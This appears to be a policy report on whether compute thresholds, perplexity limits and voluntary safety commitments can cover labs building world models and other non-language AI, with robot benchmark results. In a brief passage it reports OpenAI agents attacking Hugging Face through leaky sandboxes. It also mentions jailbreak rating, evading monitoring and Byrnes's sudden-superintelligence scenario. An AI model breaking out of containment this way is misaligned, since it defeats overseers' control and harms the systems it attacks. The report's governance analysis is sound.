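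Loss is hard to compare in practice, even between language models. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), and other companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 130, its loss per token is 0.69, and it appears to be far ahead. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

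No such adjustment works for Lab A. Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model assigns to each token that actually appeared. A latent world model does not assign probabilities to tokens, so its perplexity is undefined.

The prediction error that training reduces can't substitute for these tests, because the model creates the representations it predicts. If a lab halved every number in them, the average squared error would fall by three-quarters, but the model would be no better at anything. In the worst case, the first network gives every scene the same representation, so the second network predicts it with zero error and the system is useless. Developers take care to prevent this, but the error still depends on each model's own representations, so nobody can compare two labs' errors or set a limit on them.

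Other designs fall in between:

- **Evo 2** has a perplexity, and Wei and colleagues measured it, but it describes how well the model predicts DNA. Nobody could compare it with OpenAI's figures for code.
- **A video model** like Lab C's might have one if it predicts video tokens one at a time. That number would not be comparable either.
- **A diffusion language model** does predict text, but its developers can usually calculate only an upper bound on its perplexity, because it does not produce tokens in a fixed order. It may therefore look weaker than it is. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen when a company trains a model to fill in blanked-out words, which is how many diffusion language models learn.

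Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, which is reasonable for today's leading developers because they all pre-train on text. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Of these, the effect on AI research is the one an evaluator could most easily test at Lab A. The evaluator could compare how quickly the lab's researchers made progress with and without the model, which would not require the model to read a question or write an answer. But the evaluator would need to see the lab's internal records, and a lab with no products and no legal duty to be tested would have to agree to share them.

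## Have alternative-paradigm labs made safety commitments?

Labs can promise to test their models even when no law requires it. AI companies have made most of their joint promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A few also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association with safety conditions for membership. AMI Labs, World Labs, Liquid AI and Inception are not listed as signatories to either agreement or as members of the Forum.

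### What the signatories promise

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. The first 16 signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which it considered a severe risk intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. Signatories promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and to assign staff and resources to this work.

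The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition doesn't mention compute or language. If the three labs signed, Lab B's model would qualify, Lab C's would not, and Lab A could argue either way, as it could under the EU AI Act. The main difference from the Act is that the commitments also cover models still in development. However, each signatory judges for itself whether its model counts.

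Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025). That made 20.

The EU Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. A signatory with such a model must write a framework that defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards for each level, estimates when its models will reach the next level, and assigns responsibility within the company. It must also notify the AI Office of the framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has the text on its page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

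The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. Their three example models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were all language models. The experts also complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking new developments at the frontier, and they recommended a foresight unit. Such a unit would be well suited to watching for labs like Lab A and Lab B.

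Still, parts of the chapter suit an unusual lab well. Signatories should assess a model together with the software people are likely to build around it, such as a world model's planner. A company may also use different safety methods if it can show that they work at least as well. Small companies can comply in simpler ways, possibly with exemptions from some reporting. That would reduce Lab B's paperwork, but its small size would not make its model less capable.

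Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company attends to severe risks, because companies without a systemic-risk model have no duties under the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list includes companies outside language modelling, such as Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, which make image generators.

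The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller, and its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety, and have a review process that could delay a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years.

Much of the Forum's work would be of little use to a lab like AMI Labs. In late 2026 the Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to find and use. Liquid AI and Inception could apply the framework to their models with few changes, but it doesn't fit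 a latent world model, which has no trained refusals to bypass.

### Which labs have signed

The table adds five labs to the four named above. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, develops methods inspired by evolution and combines existing models. Safe Superintelligence is a research company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Sapient makes the small recursive models described earlier. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Magic, an American startup, builds models that can take in unusually large amounts of code at once.

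| Lab | Seoul commitments (December 2025) | EU Code (September 2026) | Frontier Model Forum (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| World Labs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Liquid AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Inception | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sakana AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
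| Sapient Intelligence | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| LawZero | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Magic | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |

The dates are those of the lists. The Seoul list is from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the list for the Code is from the European Commission's page, and the Frontier Model Forum list is from a copy of the membership page in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*. AMD, which owns World Labs, is not on any of them either.

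The table does not cover the labs' own websites, so a lab marked "Not listed" may still have a safety policy, test results or a person in charge of safety.

A lab's absence from these lists is poor evidence that it doesn't care about safety. LawZero isn't on them, yet it exists to reduce risk. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it has $40 million from philanthropists to build an honest AI that could act as a guardrail for other systems.

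Safe Superintelligence also presents safety as its purpose. When it launched in 2024, it said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The promise includes no threshold or test, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had broken it.

### Have smaller companies kept their promises?

In February 2025, just after the deadline for the Seoul commitments, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fully met them. It gave six an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic.

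Twelve of the 20 companies on METR's list had published a framework by December 2025, and six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The startups did worst. Seven of the signatories are startups (Cohere, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and 01.AI), not counting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are no longer small. Only Cohere and Magic had published a framework, compared with 10 of the other 13 signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute finished gathering evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, which would let it give the AI Office a framework without making it public.

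Seven companies are too few to tell us much about startups in general, but they show that a small company can sign and then do nothing for more than a year without much consequence.

The frameworks that did appear vary a lot in substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Magic scored 11% and Cohere 8%. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. They graded only what each document committed the company to do, so a company with good safety practices but few written commitments would score badly.

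Two of their findings are especially relevant to alternative-paradigm labs. First, no company scored above 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. The frameworks mostly cover familiar hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If Lab A copied one of them, it would get a list of dangers written for language models and no procedure for finding the dangers specific to its own systems.

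Cohere's framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as the risk of models acting autonomously, on the grounds that research on them is immature. A world-model lab could exclude nearly every risk on the same grounds, because research on the dangers of latent world models has hardly begun.

### What a promise would add for a lab with no product

Lab A has almost no legal duties while it stays in research, so a public commitment would probably make more difference to it than to a company already selling a chatbot in Europe. The Seoul commitments would apply during development if Lab A accepted that its model was frontier AI. Lab A would then have to assess severe risks, set thresholds and protect the model from theft before it had any customers.

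A commitment would be useful mainly because the lab would set its thresholds early. For example, Lab A could promise to pause and bring in outside experts if its planner caused unsafe conditions in a simulated chemical plant more often than ordinary control software did. Once the lab has spent $280 million on a training run and promised investors a product, it will have strong reasons to interpret an awkward result generously. An employee who saw the lab ignore its threshold could also point to a specific broken promise, though in most places no official would have to act on it.

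The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page last recorded new signatories in February 2025, but Lab A could publish a framework without joining anything. METR's *Published company policies* page offers a draft framework for "pre-frontier" developers, whose models are not yet among the most advanced. Lab A could avoid arguing over the word "frontier" by applying its framework to every model above a stated amount of compute.

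Lab A could also go back on its promise. The Future of Life Institute found in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. California's fines for breaking a published framework would not apply to Lab A, so little besides its reputation would hold it to its promise unless it gave an outside evaluator access and the right to publish.

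### LeCun's argument that his systems would be safer

AMI Labs' founder, Yann LeCun, does not think AI is an extinction risk. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents going out of control and does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline of an October interview for Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), applies "zero concerns" to extinction instead.

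LeCun blames those incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on bad engineering. He argues that the agents did what people had asked them to do but the sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) were leaky, and he calls the incidents "totally preventable". Even if he is right, this is a reason for labs to make security commitments. Seoul signatories promise to invest in cybersecurity, and OpenAI was one of them, so a promise does not guarantee a good sandbox. But an outsider who knows what a lab promised can at least ask whether it kept that promise.

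Later that month, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity could not suddenly appear. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before their planes can carry passengers, but nobody has written the equivalent standards for latent world models.

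LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and then picks the actions with the lowest cost. Some of the costs, which he has since described as guardrails, are hard-wired, so the system cannot learn to ignore them. A language model's refusals, by contrast, come from training, and users sometimes find a wording that gets round them.

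A simple version for a warehouse robot might be:

cost = T + w × R

Here T is the predicted time in seconds, R is the predicted chance of hitting someone, in percent, and w is the weight the developer gives to safety. Suppose a short route takes 20 seconds with a 2% risk and a longer one takes 30 seconds with a 0.1% risk. If w is 10, the total is 20 + 20 = 40 for the short route and 30 + 1 = 31 for the long one. The robot chooses the lower total, so it takes the safer route.

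The robot checks every plan against the same rule, however the user words the request, and an inspector can read the rule. LeCun's claim is plausible for a machine with a limited job and a few known hazards.

The strongest reply is that somebody has to specify the guardrails correctly. With w at 1 instead of 10, the costs are 22 and 30.1, so the robot takes the dangerous route. A developer could avoid the trade-off by forbidding any plan with a risk above 0.5%, but would still need to think of every kind of harm that needs a limit. That is feasible in a warehouse but very hard for a system meant to work anywhere.

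The guardrail also depends on parts of the system that are learned rather than hard-wired. A rule about people needs a detector, trained on examples, that can recognise a person in a latent world model's representations. The risk estimate comes from the world model, whose training data may include few examples of people stepping out from behind a shelf. Searching for the best-scoring plan makes such errors worse, because a planner that compares thousands of routes will tend to choose one whose danger the model has underestimated.

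Guardrails also do little about misuse, because someone who stole Lab A's model could connect it to a planner with different costs.

Small-scale published tests offer some support for the idea. SafeDreamer, a system from 2023, combines a learned world model with a penalty for safety violations, and its developers reported almost no violations in several simulated robot tasks. Those tasks had few hazards, and the researchers had defined them in advance. Meta tested V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms, but measured whether the arms reached a goal, not whether they stayed within limits along the way. LeCun's claim is about far more general machines, which nobody has built yet, so it remains a prediction about how well the design will scale.

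## Could a new paradigm reach dangerous capability with far less compute?

No company has publicly built anything like Lab B, which matches the best public models with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Several researchers nevertheless think that one could, and that compute thresholds would then stop giving any warning. Their argument has four steps:

1. A compute threshold catches dangerous models only if such models need a lot of compute.
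2. A better training method could remove that need.
3. The change could come too suddenly for governments to adjust the rules.
4. It could come from a small team that no regulator was watching.

Some of the steps could be true without the others. If compute requirements fell steadily, for example, thresholds would become outdated over several years, but officials would have time to replace them.

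### How the argument developed

Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, published an early critique in 2024, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and she expected thresholds to fail. Small new models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or so earlier.

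Then the Chinese developer DeepSeek built models that rivalled leading American ones with much less compute, and van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, took this as confirmation. She adds that low-compute systems already do serious harm. A simple program at the Dutch tax agency wrongly marked families as likely benefit cheats, which led to debt collection, family separations and suicides. This case is a good reason to regulate how agencies use software, but it is weak evidence about whether a small model could help someone build a biological weapon.

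Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major rule for the most capable models assumes developers improve them mainly by scaling up pre-training. While that was true, only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, and scaling laws gave officials a rough idea of what each run would produce. If progress came from somewhere else, more companies could reach the frontier and the results would be harder to predict. This would also weaken the European Commission's power to designate models, which in practice depends on having a short list of companies to watch.

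Caputo was writing in early 2025, when developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs. Progress in pre-training has since sped up again, but apparently in large part because developers are using compute more efficiently, which also weakens compute thresholds.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a much stricter compute rule, an international ban on training models with more than a set amount of compute. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. The ban would work only if advanced models needed large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stayed harmless. A dramatically more efficient paradigm could undermine both conditions. Barnett considers such a paradigm more speculative than ordinary algorithmic progress, but he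 rates both kinds of advance as almost impossible to reverse, presumably because researchers would still know the methods.

Late detection would undermine a notification law less than a ban. The European Commission could still designate Lab B's model after noticing it, but a ban on training such a model would already have failed.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is useful to regulators because it is detectable, excludable (governments can restrict access to advanced chips) and quantifiable. The compute for a training run on ten chips would still be quantifiable, but nobody outside the lab would detect it, and nobody could realistically deny the lab ten chips.

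### Byrnes's version

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes the argument furthest. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, expects that kind of AI to make the jump. He doesn't think large language models will ever reach superintelligence, because most of their ability comes from imitating human text.

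Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of roughly the same small circuit repeated about 100 million times, and it learns everything from grammar to physics. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without a new brain design for each. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a general learning method that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes guesses that a system using this method could found and run a billion-dollar company after training with 1,000 times less compute than developers were using in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. That is less than half of Lab B's compute and slightly less than the chip-time estimate for V-JEPA 2, so if he is right, researchers already have enough chips and lack only the method.

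In practice, Byrnes expects a lab to use about ten H100s for perhaps a couple of weeks. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, that comes to about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP and $6,700. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks the new paradigm would go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in close to no time, with no more than about 30 person-years of research. Language models become useful early because they copy people, whereas a system that learns from scratch has to do most of the hard work before it is useful at all. Byrnes thinks such a system could then go well past human level with little extra effort, and gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. He says nobody knows when the paradigm will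 arrive, but that it will probably be in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it yet, because people can miss good ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He says researchers were also confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. He expects language models to matter no more to finding such a method than search engines or programming tools do. If they matter a great deal, the companies with the best models and the most chips will have a head start, and those companies already have legal duties.

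A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes that the change would be sudden. The commenter argues that someone will have an inefficient version of the method before anyone has an efficient one. The inefficient version might need 1,000 times as much compute, and a company with a huge cluster would run it anyway, probably in combination with a language model. Multiplying Byrnes's own figure by 1,000 gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for an early version. That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's, so European officials might hear of it before the efficient version existed.

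Another commenter notes that several rival designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, have matched transformers without clearly beating them. This suggests that network design may not be what holds AI back. Someone replied that it could also mean all these designs share a limitation that a very different one would not have.

Byrnes does not defend his compute figure in the post. The figure depends on what the brain computes, which others have tried to estimate more carefully.

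### The brain comparison

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating that amount. The method he trusts most counts signals across synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations (FLOP), matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

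Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at that rate from birth to age 30 would perform:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's. But the answer changes a great deal across his range.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years | Compared with the thresholds | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
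|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of the main range | 10^22 FLOP | Below all of them | $14,000 |
| 10^15, central estimate | 10^24 FLOP | Above the EU's 10^23 indicator only | $1.4 million |
| 10^17, high end of the main range | 10^26 FLOP | Level with California's | $140 million |
| 10^21, with under a 10% chance that more is needed | 10^30 FLOP | 10,000 times California's | $1.4 trillion |

Other people's estimates vary even more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP per second. Byrnes is near the low end. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he treats 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound and notes that one gaming graphics card can do about that much. A reader objected that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, while graphics cards are built for dense, regular arithmetic, so a card might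 need many more operations than a count of the brain's signals suggests.

Even if the rate is right, the total could be misleading, for several reasons:

- **Evolution.** A newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and the 30-year figure counts none of that. Byrnes replies that the human genome is too small to hold a complicated design. But a short recipe can still take an enormous search to find.
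- **Data.** Children learn by acting in the world while other people talk to them and correct them. A lab would need some equally rich source of experience, or a method that made up for its absence. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.
- **Failed experiments.** The calculation covers one training run that works. A lab would have to try many designs first, and it could easily spend more on the failures.

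The total could also be too high. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and a model could be dangerous without learning everything an adult knows. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower rate somewhat stronger than those for a higher one. The brain also may not be the most efficient design possible.

A single H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's rate. Nobody has made one chip think like a person, so the software is clearly the hard part. The comparison is decent evidence that human-level ability need not take 10^26 FLOP, but not that anyone is close to finding out how to reach it with less.

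### How fast do compute requirements fall?

Past progress is a better guide to how quickly people find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 103 transformers and 127 other language models, mostly of an older kind. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had fallen by a factor of about three each year since 2012.

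The highest widely cited estimate of how fast compute requirements fall comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. The study scores models released from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve scores on the index, it tracks the least compute any developer had needed to reach that score and measures how fast that minimum fell. The median drop was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

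The estimates behind those two figures range from about 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another, and each rests on only a handful of models. The study's author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the data are poor.

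If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it takes only 10^23 is:

years = log(10^26 ÷ 10^23) ÷ log(r) = 3 ÷ log(r)

The logarithms are to base ten. At a threefold fall each year, this gives 3 ÷ 0.477 = 6.3 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
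| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Kumar and Manning counted two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. A developer could match them with 10^23 FLOP in about December 2026 at the fastest of these rates, or in the summer of 2031 at the slowest.

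A fixed threshold therefore begins to miss capable models within a few years, even if nobody invents a new paradigm. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has probably begun to miss them already. A comment under the MIRI study cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored high enough for the study's top level despite being well under the EU threshold.

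The fastest rates measure catching up, which is easier when a lab can distil an existing model, so they are less alarming than they look. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the training compute. Lab B could come about this way, but only after somebody had built a model large enough to exceed the thresholds, so officials would at least know that the capability existed. Newer models may also be better at benchmarks than at real work, which would make the fall in required compute look larger than it is.

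Compute thresholds also exclude the compute a model uses after training. Reasoning models improve their answers by running for longer, and one estimate equates the switch to such models with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A small recursive model could benefit in the same way. Barnett points out that if dangerous performance required a lot of running time, it might still need a large cluster that officials could monitor.

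### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the rates above assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same proportion for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found it badly wrong for the most important improvements.

Researchers trained small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and removed modern refinements to see how much each had contributed. Most of the refinements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together with the move from an older design to the transformer, they produced a 7.9-fold saving. Because their effects overlapped, this was less than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate effects. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data and other changes the researchers could not test brought the total to about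 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gains from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They then projected the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

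| Source of the saving | Projected size |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Much of the apparently steady flow of inventions was therefore a couple of inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

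Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the starting point. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with a plain transformer. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the compute needed by today's methods will keep falling.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same research to work out what this means for policy. It compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute to a 155-fold gain for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the transformer. A cap on the size of training runs should therefore remain effective for longer than a threefold yearly fall in required compute implies.

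This is good news about thresholds, but it applies to Lab B less than one might think, because the "large" scale in the projection is only a quarter of Lab B's compute and would cost less than $20,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A startup can now afford most of the gains that needed scale in 2023, but it can't assume that the compute requirement will keep falling at the historical rate if its own compute stays the same.

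The projection is uncertain. Epoch AI calls it heroic because it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 FLOP to a scale about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues say that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress, partly because models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute.

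The study also gives the paradigm argument some support. It finds that by far the largest gain came from replacing one design with another, and suggests that future progress may depend on finding new architectures, which is what most alternative-paradigm labs are trying to do. If the next design brought a 352-fold saving, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.8 × 10^23. That is far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold but still more than five times Lab B's compute. Matching Lab B would take a 2,000-fold saving.

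### How much compute does a discovery take?

A small team also has to discover the method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

Most of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments for the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could now do the same computation in 29 hours for less than $60. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, although some needed many chips at once for short tests. If a government had limited researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about half of the innovations would still have been possible.

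These figures leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, and the earlier research that each innovation built on. They also leave out later tests at larger scale, which is a serious omission if Gundlach and colleagues are right. A design whose advantage grows with compute may look no better than its rivals, or even worse, when tested with little compute, so a small team could invent the next transformer without realising it.

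Total compute also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of it. If that growth continued, a typical innovation in this group would need around 10^24 FLOP by 2028, or about $1.4 million of chip time at the same rental price. A well-funded startup could easily afford that, though a hobbyist could not.

### Which steps survive?

Thresholds clearly depend on large training runs, but much more efficient methods are almost certainly possible, as the brain suggests. The DeepSeek figure shows that gradual improvement can bring a strong model under the EU threshold without a new paradigm. It would be reckless to assume that 10^25 FLOP will separate dangerous models from harmless ones in 2030.

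A sudden change has much weaker support. The transformer is the best precedent, and its advantage took years of growing compute to appear in full. Byrnes could answer that a brain-like system would not follow that pattern, because it would not need huge amounts of data and compute. That may be true, but nobody has built one, so his estimate of two years or less rests on his theory of how the brain works.

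A small team could plausibly invent a new paradigm, but it is less likely to be the first to build something dangerous with it. Eight chips were enough to develop the transformer, but the researchers using them worked at Google, and the companies that could train at the largest scale gained the most from it. A small lab could stay ahead of those companies only if its new method worked unusually well with little compute.

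Barnett recommends acting early because nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as giving officials the means to learn about unusual models. Lowering every threshold now to address Byrnes's scenario is harder to justify. A threshold low enough to cover his ten-chip training run would also cover thousands of harmless projects, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could enforce it.

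## How close are these labs to dangerous capability, and would a breakthrough stay with them?

Byrnes's scenario depends on a method that nobody is known to have found. Published latent world models and small recursive models are a long way from dangerous capability. The best of them can move a cup across a table, or solve some abstract puzzles after training on examples from those same puzzles. Language models now do far better on the puzzles and compete strongly with them in robotics. A lab could have something better that it hasn't published, so published results are only a rough guide to what labs can do.

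### Latent world models on real robots

In the V-JEPA 2 robot experiments, Assran and colleagues gave each goal as a picture and tried each task ten times in each of two laboratories, varying details such as the object's location or the starting pose. The arm always reached an empty target position, but handling objects was harder. To move an object, the planner received three pictures in turn: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place.

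Meta researchers published a larger successor, *RoboJEPA*, in October 2026 (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). They trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner received only a single picture of the finished task, so it had to find the steps leading to it.

| Model | How researchers gave the goal | Grasp an object | Pick up and place it |
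|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | Pictures | 15% (cup), 0% (box) | 15% (cup), 10% (box) |
| V-JEPA 2 | Pictures, one for each stage | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 80% (cup), 65% (box) |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One picture | 67% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Written instruction | 5% | 53% |

Octo and π0.5 are robot models that learned by copying demonstrations. Each V-JEPA 2 figure comes from only 20 attempts, which may be why the arms seemed better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. RoboJEPA had less help than V-JEPA 2, so its 27% is not a step backwards. But a robot that fails to move an object in nearly three attempts out of four is far from capable of the harms that safety frameworks cover.

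V-JEPA 2's results support part of LeCun's case against generating the whole scene. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2 and a version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, the same planning job. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and completed most of the tasks. However, the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

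Zholus and colleagues also found a scaling law for this type of model:

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the average error when the model predicts nine steps ahead, C is training compute, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two largest models quite accurately.

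Skills appeared in a regular order as training compute rose. In simulation, models could steer the arm at about 10^20 FLOP, and at about 3 × 10^20 they could steer it while holding an object. They began to get round an obstacle at about 10^21, and no model trained with less than about 10^22 could push an object towards a target. A regulator could learn something about this family's physical skills from its training compute. That was far from obvious when lawmakers chose compute thresholds for language models.

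The same formula suggests that extra compute will soon stop helping. At 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the largest model's predicted error on real-robot video was already within about 3% of E, the lowest error the formula allows. Zholus and colleagues think further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data. Lab A used about 2,000 times as much compute, and most of it would be wasted if it had only the public robot recordings to train on.

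### Where world models fail

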